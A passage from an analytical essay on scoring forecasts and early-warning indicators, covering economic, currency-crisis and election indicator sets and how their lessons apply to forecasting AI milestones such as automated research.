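The table also depends on the window, which is the time allowed for an event to follow an alarm. Suppose that two of the six false alarms in the invented case came exactly one year too early, and that the events were several years apart. With a window of two years instead of one, those two alarms become hits, and five of the nine alarms are right. But eight of the 40 years now have an event within the window, so an alarm raised at random would be right 20% of the time instead of 10%. The indicator's accuracy stays at 82.5%, while the accuracy of never raising an alarm falls from 90% to 80%. The indicator is now more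 accurate than that baseline, although the alarms and events are the same. If the events came exactly ten years apart, a ten-year window would make every alarm right.

A longer window also makes a correct alarm less useful, because it narrows down the event's date less. An alarm can also come too late. If the official needs six months to prepare and two of the three events with a warning happened in March, an alarm in January gave her enough time to prepare for only one of the four events. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) therefore includes the timing and stability of signals among its criteria.

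For currency crises, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, set the window at 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, kept that window but warned that results depend heavily on such choices. The definition of a crisis also affects the results. Edison counted a crisis when an index of pressure on a currency rose 2.5 standard deviations above its average, where earlier researchers had used three. The lower threshold, which Edison called "somewhat arbitrary", produced more crises to predict.

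### Forecasts of dates

A forecast of when a milestone will arrive implies a probability for every possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares all of them with what happened. If *F*(*s*) is the stated probability of arrival by time *s*, and the milestone arrives at time *t*, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − 1{*s* ≥ *t*})² d*s*,

where 1{*s* ≥ *t*} is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it have arrived by *s*?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all deadlines. For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, it equals the size of the error, in years.

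A milestone that has not arrived has no *t*. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend stopping the integral at the date of scoring. The milestone has not arrived by any deadline up to that date, so the penalty is the sum of the squared probabilities that the forecaster gave to arrival by each of those deadlines. The method also works for a forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive, because it ignores her probabilities for later dates.

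Suppose the official puts the yearly probability of automated research at 18%, and an analyst in her office, who treated the signs as independent, puts it at 40%. Suppose also that the milestone arrives in 2029. We can approximate the CRPS by checking their forecasts at the end of each year, starting with 2027.

| Scored at the end of | Official (18% a year) | Analyst (40% a year) |
|---|---|---|
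| 2028 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 2029 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 2030 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 2031 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The official is well ahead at the end of 2028 but behind two years later. Taggart and colleagues found similar reversals in a simulation. The score up to a given date measures how good the forecasts were for people who made their decisions before that date, so someone planning for 2031 needs a later score.

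Scoring only the AI milestones that have arrived will favour forecasters who expect everything soon. Taggart and colleagues show the same effect by simulating the failure times of 10,000 products. Two forecasters had the same information, but one used it correctly and the other consistently predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted too early got the better score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better).

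A similar bias affects questions with a deadline, such as "Will this happen before 2036?", which can close early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had closed early like this. They advise using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the scoring date.

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for events that have not yet happened and described it as proper, but Taggart and colleagues explain that it is not. The score applies the full CRPS, including deadlines after the cut-off, to events that have happened, but stops at the cut-off for events that have not. A forecaster can therefore improve her score by shifting the probability she places on dates after the cut-off to earlier dates.

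Forecasters who give a single date should also say whether it is a median or a mean. A median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, can be scored fairly even when scoring stops at a cut-off date. Taggart and colleagues prove that a mean cannot, because it depends on the probabilities the forecaster gave to dates after the cut-off, which nobody can check yet.

### Ten milestones that rise and fall together

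A checklist of ten AI milestones looks like ten tests of a forecaster. If most of them depend on whether AI progress stays fast, it is closer to one or two. The usual correction is the effective sample size,

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of milestones and *ρ* is the correlation between the forecaster's scores on any two of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from an AI model, but the arithmetic is the same. With a correlation of 0.5, ten milestones carry as much evidence about the forecaster's average score as 1.8 independent ones. A hundred carry as much as 1.98, and no number can carry more than 1/*ρ*, which is 2. At a correlation of 0.2, ten milestones are worth 3.6. The official would have to guess the correlation, because one run of history is not enough to estimate it.

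Correlation between milestones also makes it easy to look good by gambling. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and ten milestones will all arrive if progress is fast but none will if it is slow. An honest forecaster says 50% for each and gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A gambler says 95% for each and averages either 0.0025 or 0.90. Her expected score is worse, at about 0.45, but half the time she will look almost perfect. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about questions on American politics in 2025 that depended on the 2024 election, and they quote the winner of a 2022 contest who deliberately shaped the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides all the results.

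Summed logarithmic scores can mislead for the same reason. The honest forecaster knew that the ten milestones were linked, and she gave the actual outcome an even chance. Her scores total 6.9, which would correspond to a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the milestones were independent.

### Wording, judges and what to fix in advance

Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to OpenAI having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Under OpenAI's own definition, her Brier score is 0.04. Under a stricter definition that requires a 50% success rate, which OpenAI's agents missed, it is 0.64. A better-informed rival who said 90% would have scored 0.01 under the first definition, an improvement of 0.03, while the choice of definition changes the first forecaster's score by 0.60, or 20 times as much.

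Judges also make mistakes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one system that settled questions automatically, and they show that such errors can reward forecasters for reporting less confidence than they have. If a judge gets 3% of questions wrong, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an event should expect it to be recorded as having happened only about 97% of the time, so she gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting about 97%.

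Any choice that a forecaster leaves open until she has seen the outcomes gives her a way to improve her score without forecasting better. Before the first outcome comes in, the official should write down:

- the items in her set, and what she will do if the publisher of a test withdraws it;
- the threshold for each item, including the version of the test and the required success rate;
- the weights, which for her means the starting probability, the likelihood ratios and any allowance for overlap;
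- the window, with its first and last dates, the shortest useful lead time and the date of scoring;
- the baseline, as a rule that gives a number without further judgement, such as 11% a year or a trend with a fixed doubling time;
- the judge, who should have no stake in the result, and the sources the judge will use to settle each question.

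## The record in economics and politics, where outcomes repeat

Recessions, currency crises and presidential elections recur, so forecasters can test an indicator set on outcomes its designers had not seen. In each of these fields, sets that closely matched past outcomes did worse on later ones.

### Recessions

In late 1937, as the American economy contracted sharply, the Treasury asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistics would show that a recovery was beginning. Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, examined 487 monthly and quarterly series, a few of which went back to the 1880s or earlier. They kept a series if it had turned upward before at least two-thirds of the recoveries in its record, after at least two-thirds of them, or within three months of at least two-thirds. This left 71 series,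 which a closer screening reduced to 21.

Pig iron production had one of the best records. Over 15 business cycles, it turned upward an average of three months before recoveries, though the timing ranged from 13 months before to one month after. The cases in which it did not lead had all come since 1914. Many other series had much shorter records. Residential building contracts led by four months on average, but the data covered only four cycles.

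The method made the indicators look better than they were in two ways. Mitchell and Burns chose the series by how well they fitted past recoveries, but had partly dated those recoveries by when the series turned. When a recession had two low points, they usually took the later one as its end, which they acknowledged made leads more common than lags.

Mitchell and Burns also warned that a turn is much easier to see afterwards. Figures arrived a month or two late, and most series kept moving in one direction for only two or three months at a time, so a rise during a recession could easily be noise. In the autumn of 1932, a large share of the most trustworthy indicators rose together, but the economy then relapsed and reached a new low in March 1933. To test the list, they suggested looking only at the figures available six, four and two months before each past recovery. They added that a high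 score should arouse suspicion, because it is hard to read old data without using knowledge of what happened next.

The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index descends from this list. It has ten components, including hours worked in manufacturing, new claims for unemployment insurance, orders, building permits, stock prices, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and consumers' expectations. The Conference Board adjusts the components so that volatile ones do not dominate, then adds them up, which is close to the equal weighting that Dawes defended. A 2003 chart shows the index turning before every peak and trough in the American economy since 1959.

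That chart uses revised data and a list of components that nobody had in 1959. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the index using only the figures available when each forecast would have been made, including provisional numbers. The revised index helped to predict industrial production, but the index as originally published did not. They suspected that the changes in components were responsible. If each new set of components is chosen because it fits past recessions, the rebuilt index will look as though it had predicted them.

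The Conference Board took over the index from the US government in the mid-1990s. Two of its economists, McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), later replied in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* that most changes in composition happened because a statistical agency stopped publishing a series or better data became available. They found no evidence that anyone had run formal exercises to fit the index to the past. But they conceded that the 1996 revision removed two false signals from the historical record, and that they could not rule out overfitting.

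Their own test covers 1989 to 2002 and uses the leading index as published. They forecast growth in the Conference Board's coincident index one, three and six months ahead, and their baseline is an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values. Adding the leading index improved the forecasts across a broad range of models.

Researchers outside the Conference Board got more mixed results. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the leading index could predict industrial production in real time, contrary to Diebold and Rudebusch. But it did not predict the coincident index significantly more accurately than simple autoregressive models did. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) also reports significant real-time predictive ability for industrial production, one to six months ahead, between 1989 and 2009. The index therefore seems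 to contain some early information about output, though much less than the chart of perfect leads since 1959 suggests, and how much it adds depends on the target and the baseline.

### An index that predicted well until the recession came

James Stock and Mark Watson tried to improve on the official index with better statistics. *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1989) proposed a leading index of seven series, only two of them from the official index, and a "Recession Index" that estimated the probability of a recession six months later. Two interest-rate measures were especially useful in past data: the extra interest that private borrowers pay compared with the government, and the gap between long-term and short-term rates.

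The first recession after publication began in the summer of 1990. The new indexes had done well until then, but the leading index failed to forecast the sharp declines of October and November. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators*, Stock and Watson (1992) attribute an important part of the error to the financial variables. Interest rates had given good warnings of recessions that followed a tightening of monetary policy, but policy had not been particularly tight before this one.

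Choosing different indicators would probably not have helped Stock and Watson forecast the 1990 downturn. They checked 45, and almost all failed to predict it. The published version of *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* lists a few exceptions, including building permits, consumer expectations, oil prices, help-wanted advertising and stock prices. Stock and Watson point out that these are easy to recognise afterwards and ask how anyone could have identified them beforehand. Past performance would not have been enough, because these indicators had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s.

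The lesson of 1990 would not have been much help in the next recession, in 2001. Stock and Watson's *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?* (2003) lists stock prices, unemployment claims and the gap between interest rates as the indicators that gave some warning. Of these, only stock prices are also on the list for 1990.

The Leading Economic Index has since failed in the opposite direction, with a false alarm. It fell for about two years from early 2022, and the Conference Board repeatedly forecast a recession before withdrawing the forecast in February 2024. The NBER committee that officially dates American recessions has dated none between 2022 and 2024, and the economy grew by almost 3% in 2023. The committee has taken between four and 21 months to announce past turning points, so it would probably have announced a recession by now.

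This was a false alarm by the standard of the previous section. One plausible explanation is that the index relies heavily on manufacturing and interest rates, while spending on services kept the economy growing after the pandemic. The Conference Board had forecast a recession, so a slowdown in manufacturing alone would not make the forecast correct, even if the index detected one.

### The signals method for currency crises

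A currency crisis is a sudden fall in a currency's value, or a heavy loss of the foreign reserves that a government spends to prevent such a fall. A single country has few crises, so economists pool data from many countries. Kaminsky and colleagues used monthly data from 1970 to 1995 for 20 countries, which had 76 crises in that period. They dated a crisis to any month in which a weighted average of depreciation and reserve losses rose more than three standard deviations above its mean.

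They chose 15 candidate indicators based on economic theory and the availability of monthly data. These included exports, reserves, domestic credit, interest rates, stock prices and the real exchange rate, which adjusts a currency's value for differences in inflation. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

Each threshold is a percentile of a country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, the indicator gives a signal whenever a country's credit growth is in the top fifth of its historical values. The same percentile can correspond to a different growth rate in each country. A rate that is alarming in a country with stable credit may be normal in one where credit is volatile.

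To set the percentile, the method sorts every month into one of four groups: *A* months with a correct signal, *B* with a false signal, *C* with no signal before a crisis, and *D* with no signal and no crisis. It then chooses the percentile that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which in its adjusted form is

[*B* / (*B* + *D*)] / [*A* / (*A* + *C*)].

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. It is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a signal from an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 multiplies the odds of a crisis by four, while a signal from one with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

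Kaminsky later combined the indicators by adding up those giving a signal, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. She converted the total into a probability by checking how often totals of that size had preceded a crisis. Each weight is the indicator's likelihood ratio, but the method adds these ratios, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them. Basing the probability on past outcomes makes up for some of the overlap between indicators.

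### The test of 1997

In July 1997 Thailand's currency collapsed, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well each of three models proposed before the crisis would have prepared someone using it in late 1996.

Berg and Pattillo first tried to reproduce the original results of the signals method and only partly succeeded. Kaminsky and colleagues had found 12 of their 15 indicators informative. Using the same countries and years, Berg and Pattillo found eight. The other four had noise-to-signal ratios above 1, which means they gave signals more often in quiet times than before crises. Small revisions to the data may explain some of the difference. Kaminsky and colleagues had also listed output and equity prices among the indicators with the best records, but in Berg and Pattillo's own sample of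 23 countries, growth in industrial production had a ratio of 1.14 and growth in stock prices a ratio of 1.59.

Berg and Pattillo then set the thresholds with data up to April 1995 and applied them to the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996. They counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis was above 25%. The table shows the results in country-months.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
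|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The model gave an alarm in only a quarter of the months that preceded a crisis, and 63% of its alarms were false. It classified 69% of the months correctly, while a model that never gave an alarm would have been right in 73%. Even so, crises were more likely after an alarm. They followed 37% of the time after an alarm and 24% of the time without one, a difference that Berg and Pattillo found statistically significant.

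That comparison probably overstates the evidence. The 122 pre-crisis months amount to about six countries observed for 20 months each, and the 24-month windows of neighbouring months overlap almost entirely. A country that got an alarm in May was likely to get another in June, and whether both were correct depended on the same crisis.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm was about 1.65. The official from the earlier sections, who started at 20%, would have moved to 29% after an alarm. A stricter threshold would have made the alarms more reliable but too rare to be of much use as warnings. When Berg and Pattillo required a probability above 50% for an alarm, five of the six alarms were correct, but 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months passed without one.

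The model was better at ranking countries by how severe their crises would be. Its probabilities for 1996 had a rank correlation of 0.54 with crisis severity in 1997 and explained 28% of the variation. But Thailand, where the crisis started and was most severe, had an estimated probability below 17% throughout 1996, as did Indonesia. Brazil and the Philippines were above 30%, and neither met the definition of a crisis country.

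The other two models did worse. One, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69% of the variation in how hard Mexico's 1994 crisis hit 20 countries. Berg and Pattillo tested several versions on the 1997 crises, and the best explained 5%. Tornell then modified the model, fitted it to the 1994 crisis alone and obtained good "predictions" for 1997. Berg and Pattillo did not count this as a success because he chose the modifications after 1997, and they cite later work in which the modified model performed poorly on the 1998 crises.

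Berg and Pattillo answer the question in their title with "yes, but not very well". Kaminsky (2000) is more optimistic. She examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian crises were not of a new kind and that crises generally strike economies already in distress, which makes fragility a useful warning. Both positions can be right if indicators are better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will start. Berg and Pattillo also note that the obvious alternatives had helped little. The credit rating agency Moody's did not downgrade most of the crisis countries until mid-1997 or later.

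Berg and Pattillo added two indicators that economists already considered important before 1997, the current account balance and the level of money relative to reserves. This raised the share of pre-crisis months with an alarm from 25% to 32%. In related work, they replaced the thresholds with a regression that used the full measurements, which generally forecast better. They found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold has special significance.

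### The Keys to the White House

Election forecasting has fewer outcomes but a famous indicator set. In 1981 Allan Lichtman, an American historian, and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who studied earthquake prediction, searched the 31 presidential elections from 1860 to 1980 for conditions that separated the president's party's wins from its losses. They produced a list of statements, now 13, that are true when conditions favour the president's party. If six or more are false, the system predicts that the party will lose.

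Four of the keys concern the political contest. They require that the president's party gained House seats compared with the previous midterm election, that it had no serious fight over the nomination, that the sitting president is running, and that there is no significant third party. Two more concern the economy, one during the election campaign and one over the whole term. The rest require a major change in policy, no sustained social unrest, no major scandal, no major failure abroad, a major success abroad, a charismatic candidate for the president's party, and an uncharismatic opponent.

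Every key has the same weight, and the threshold was set to fit elections whose winners were known, so matching the elections up to 1980 is not evidence that the system can forecast. Since then Lichtman has made 11 forecasts in advance, from 1984 to 2024. Nobody disputes that eight of them were right, but people disagree about the other three.

In 2000 Lichtman predicted that Al Gore would win. Gore won the national popular vote by about half a million votes but lost the Electoral College to George W. Bush. Lichtman counts this as a success because he had said before the election that the keys predicted the popular vote. He also argues that Gore would have carried Florida if officials had not rejected a disproportionate number of ballots from Black voters.

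In 2016 Lichtman predicted a victory for Donald Trump when most forecasters expected Hillary Clinton to win. Trump became president but lost the popular vote by almost three million. In 2024 the journalists Lars Emerson and Michael Lovito pointed out that an article Lichtman published shortly before the 2016 election still said he was predicting the popular vote. Lichtman replied that he had switched to predicting the winner of the presidency in 2016, because large Democratic majorities in a few states had made the popular vote diverge from the Electoral College. He described the change in a 2020 article. He had also told reporters before the 2016 election that Trump would win, and most people would have taken that to mean the presidency.

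In 2024 he predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Trump won both the popular vote and the Electoral College. The table compares three ways of scoring the record.

| Target | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | Correct forecasts, 1984–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular vote | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 of 11 |
| Winner of the presidency | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 of 11 |
| Popular vote to 2012, then the presidency | Right | Right | Wrong | 10 of 11 |

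Lichtman has nine successes under either target if it stays fixed, and a tenth only if the target changes between 2000 and 2016. If he had given every forecast a 90% probability, that change would have cut his average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.08.

Nine out of 11 is still a good record. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 3% of the time. But a coin toss is a weak baseline, since several of these elections were lopsided and other methods also called them correctly. Lichtman often announced his forecasts months or years ahead, so a fair comparison would use other forecasts made at the same time.

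The keys also leave room for judgement. In September 2024 the election forecaster Nate Silver said he counted at least seven keys in Trump's favour, which would have reversed the prediction. Lichtman, who had counted at most five, replied that Silver did not know how to apply them. He maintains that the definitions limit a forecaster's discretion. To count as charismatic, for example, a candidate must have broad appeal across party lines, so Trump's devoted following is not enough. Such definitions make the keys less arbitrary than they look, but a test of the system is partly a test of Lichtman's judgement unless other people get the same answers when they apply them.

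After the election, Lichtman acknowledged that his forecast had been wrong. He blamed an unprecedented level of disinformation and the Democrats' public break with President Biden. Either might have changed the result, but neither was one of his keys. If a forecaster can attribute each miss to an exceptional cause outside the system, he never has to revise it.

### What carries over to AI

The problem Diebold and Rudebusch found also arises in AI, because companies and testing organisations correct errors in tests, rerun models with better settings and withdraw tests that are no longer useful. A forecaster who uses today's scores to study progress in 2024 will therefore see figures that nobody had in 2024. To find out whether an indicator would have given useful warning, she needs the scores as first published, with their publication dates. The official should keep a dated copy of every figure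 she uses, including OpenAI's estimates of how many tasks its agents complete.

Relationships between indicators and targets are also likely to be at least as unstable in AI as in economics. Mitchell and Burns left out railroad purchases, which had once strongly led recoveries, because they no longer did. They also noted that nobody making the same list 30 or 40 years earlier could have included car production. AI tests are replaced much faster. The best models mastered the MMLU test within about three years, which was too little time to learn what usually follows a given score.

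False alarms are the most immediate problem for the official. She gave her signs likelihood ratios of 1.8, 2 and 3 with no past cases to base them on. The signals method drew on about 70 crises over 25 years, and in the 1997 test an alarm at the 25% threshold had a ratio of 1.65. A forecaster with no record should hesitate to claim a higher ratio than that. Her figures may not be too high, however, since signs in AI research may be easier to interpret than those in currency markets.

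An AI forecaster's main disadvantage is that the automation of AI research can happen only once. Kaminsky and colleagues could set a threshold by counting how often crises followed earlier signals, and other economists could test it on the next crisis. The AI forecaster can do neither. She could pool smaller milestones, much as they pooled countries, but she would have to assume that whatever predicts a test score also predicts the automation of research. Economic indicators also rise and fall, so forecasters can count false alarms during quiet periods, whereas most AI measurements have only risen and offer few such periods.

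Governments try to prevent recessions and currency crises, whereas AI companies usually try to reach their milestones. If a government heeds a warning and avoids a crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm, and Berg and Pattillo note that an early warning system might stop working once it is published. AI companies choose their goal, direct money and researchers towards it, and sometimes decide whether they have met it, as OpenAI did with its automated research intern. A company's announcement can therefore be good evidence that something matching its wording will arrive on time, but it is weaker evidence about a stricter milestone that the company did not choose, such as AI that sets its own research priorities.

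## The problem of choosing indicators after the fact

Allan Lichtman and Vladimir Keilis-Borok chose the Keys to the White House to fit elections whose winners they already knew, and the economists who built the currency-crisis models set their thresholds in much the same way. Both are examples of after-the-fact selection, which means choosing indicators, thresholds or weights after seeing the outcomes used to test them. This makes an indicator set look more accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on how many candidates the forecaster could choose from and how many outcomes were available for testing them.

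### Luck among many candidates

Suppose an event happens in about half of all years, and a yes-or-no indicator is unrelated to it. The indicator has an even chance of being right in any one year, so its chance of being right eight years in a row is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. A forecaster who named this indicator in advance and then saw it be right eight years in a row would have reason to be impressed.

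Suppose instead that she looks through 500 indicators, all useless and all independent of one another, and keeps the one with the best record over the same eight years. The chance that at least one of them is right every time is

1 − (255/256)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

The more candidates she tries, the longer a perfect record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Useless candidates | Chance that at least one matches eight outcomes | Correct calls in a row needed to push that chance below 5% |
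|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5 |
| 20 | 8% | 9 |
| 100 | 32% | 11 |
| 500 | 86% | 14 |
| 8,000 | Almost 100% | 18 |

Few forecasters knowingly test 500 indicators, but 20 data series with five possible thresholds and five possible windows already make 500 versions. Combining the series into indexes adds many more. There are 1,140 ways to pick three series out of 20, and if each series can have a weight of one or two, there are nearly 8,000 different indexes. Forecasters can also choose the starting year of a trend line, which adds further versions.

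Versions of one series overlap, since neighbouring thresholds give the same signal in most years. This lowers the chance of finding at least one perfect match, but the average number of matches stays at about two in 500. The matches therefore come in clusters, and a forecaster who finds one may be falsely reassured because several thresholds seem to work equally well.

Matches are also much easier to find when the outcomes are nearly all the same, as they are for AI measurements that rise almost every year. If an event happens in 90% of years and an unrelated indicator predicts it in 90% of years, the indicator has a 20% chance of being right eight years in a row.

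A perfect record is still evidence that an indicator is good. A good indicator, one that is right 90% of the time, has a 43% chance of making eight correct calls out of eight, so the record is about 110 times as likely from a good indicator as from a useless one. The search changes the starting odds. If a forecaster had good reason to give an indicator an even chance of being good, eight correct calls would raise that chance to 99%. If she found it among 500 candidates of which only five were good, the same record would raise its chance from 1% to about 53%.

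### What happened to published stock predictors

Finance has the best measurements of this effect, because economists have published hundreds of predictors of stock returns and new returns arrive every month. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics, such as size or recent price rises, that 80 studies had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst.

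These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the years covered by the original studies. The return was 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff consider two explanations for the decline. The first is statistical bias. Researchers searched through many variables, and some of those they published had predicted returns only by chance. In that case, the return should fall as soon as the original data end. The second is that investors read the research and trade on it, which moves prices and shrinks the opportunity. In that case, the return should fall mainly after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline before publication as the most that bias could explain, since some investors may have seen a paper before it came out. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading.

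McLean and Pontiff also found evidence that investors traded on the published predictors. Trading in the relevant stocks increased after publication, and returns fell further where the stocks were cheap and easy to trade. Returns also declined the most for the predictors whose original returns were highest. McLean and Pontiff see this as another sign that investors had learned about the predictors, but selection would have the same effect, because the most impressive records tend to contain the most luck.

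The 26% is a rough estimate. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff had put the two declines at about 10% and 35%. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, calculate that the published figure is compatible with anything from 0% to 46%, because the gap between the end of the data and publication is only a few years long. They get a more precise answer from the strength of the original results. In their simplest model, each measured effect is a true effect plus a chance error. If true effects vary across candidates by *s* times the typical error, then the average share of a measured effect that is due to luck is

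1 / (1 + *s*²).

For stock predictors, they estimate that *s* is about 3, so luck accounts for about a tenth of the published effect. More elaborate models give 10–15%. On this view, most of the later decline occurred because predictors that had worked became less effective.

This is less reassuring for AI than for finance, because *s* depends on the amount of data. With a ninth as much data, the chance errors would be three times as large, *s* would be 1, and half of the measured effect would be due to luck.

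Data are scarcer for forecasts of the stock market as a whole, which has only one return a month, while the other studies could compare thousands of companies. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables that researchers had proposed since 2008 for predicting the market's returns. More than a third no longer had a significant relationship with returns, even though the new test included the original years. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample. Using an earlier version of that work, Chen and Zimmermann note that only 10 of 21 variables said to have worked in real-time forecasts even pointed in the same direction on re-examination. Someone forecasting AI milestones has one history and a handful of milestones to work with, so their problem is much closer to forecasting the whole market than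 to comparing companies.

Evidence from finance suggests that a good theory gives little protection to a forecaster who chooses indicators after the fact. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer form about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and keep those with a statistically significant record. After the original sample period, these ratios kept 51% of their returns, compared with 53% for predictors from peer-reviewed papers. Predictors that the papers explained as a reward for risk did no better than the computer's. The result also shows that blind searching can find real relationships when there are plenty of data. The mistake is to report the best indicator's record as though there had been no search.

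### How selection enters AI forecasts

AI forecasters choose which indicators to list, which tests to follow and what a score implies, and they make many of these choices after seeing what AI systems can do. These choices are smaller than a search through thousands of ratios, which AI forecasters rarely do.

One way to choose indicators after the fact is to start from a success and look back for warning signs. A list of achievements that preceded ChatGPT would probably include GPT-3, which wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020. It would probably omit IBM's Watson, which answered questions in ordinary English well enough to beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A forecaster who lists only achievements that led to a success can learn how often successes had precursors, but not how often similar achievements were followed by no success, which she also needs for a likelihood ratio.

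Another bias comes from the need for clear resolution criteria. The tasks that are easiest to specify and score are also the easiest to train AI systems on, so AI systems tend to master them first. Suppose 20 abilities matter for a target, and only ten of them can be tested clearly. If AI systems have eight of those ten and two of the other ten, the full list is half complete, but a checklist of the testable items is 80% complete. Publishing the checklist in advance does not correct this bias.

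Tests also become too easy as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to extend its set of tasks. Designers have to replace a test once the best models score near the top, but this interrupts the series of comparable scores. They can also create an artificial rise if they keep only the questions that current models fail. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly half the time, at random. If the designers keep the 500 or so that it got wrong, its score on the new test starts at zero. The same model would score about 50% if they ran it again, so part of the next model's apparent progress would be this rebound.

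People can also change what counts as reaching the target. A sceptic may decide that a test never measured anything important once a model passes it, and a company can declare a goal met under a loose reading, as OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern allowed. Some definitions make this easier than others. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, considers the "automated coder" milestone reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the discussion below the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked how anyone would recognise that moment, since companies may never face such a choice. The reader also asked what would count if AI made development ten or a hundred times faster but still needed engineers for one skill it lacked.

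The least visible choice is the rule that turns an indicator into a date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives a clear example. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had estimated that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. He cut this to one year because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model that Anthropic had just released. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

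The formula for extrapolating a time horizon gives a rough estimate of the new requirement's effect. Dividing the requirement by three removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. Kokotajlo now estimates that each doubling takes four months, so this removes a little over six months from the forecast. His median moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the shift came from the requirement. The group's own model is more complicated than this formula, and other changes contributed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, partly because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend.

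Opus 4.6 therefore entered the forecast twice. Its measured time horizon was part of the data behind the faster trend, and its impressiveness lowered the threshold the trend had to reach. If both reflect the same underlying skill, this is the same double counting that inflated the official's first forecast.

### Learning or fitting

Kokotajlo had a reasonable case for revising the horizon requirement. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, so the three-year figure was always an estimate. If coding agents turn out to be more useful than expected at their current horizons, that suggests a shorter horizon may be enough, and a forecaster who refused to revise the requirement would be ignoring information. The April update gives some evidence of usefulness beyond METR's tests, such as Anthropic's Claude Code reaching annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after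 its release.

The group has also revised its dates in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI research by AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the AI 2027 scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The April update moved the dates closer again, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These revisions count against the suspicion that the forecasters always find reasons for earlier dates. They do not rule out fitting, because a model that is refitted to every new data point will also move in both directions.

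Learning is easier to distinguish from fitting if the forecaster said beforehand what would change her mind. In the April discussion, the group told a reader that three kinds of evidence could move its dates: a clear acceleration in METR's trend, studies of how much AI speeds up programmers (uplift studies), and revenue from AI coding. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added uplift and revenue to the model. This looks more like learning than the April change does, since the forecasters had named the indicators beforehand. But they had not said what level of uplift or revenue would imply which date, so when the data arrived they were still mostly free to decide how far it should move their dates.

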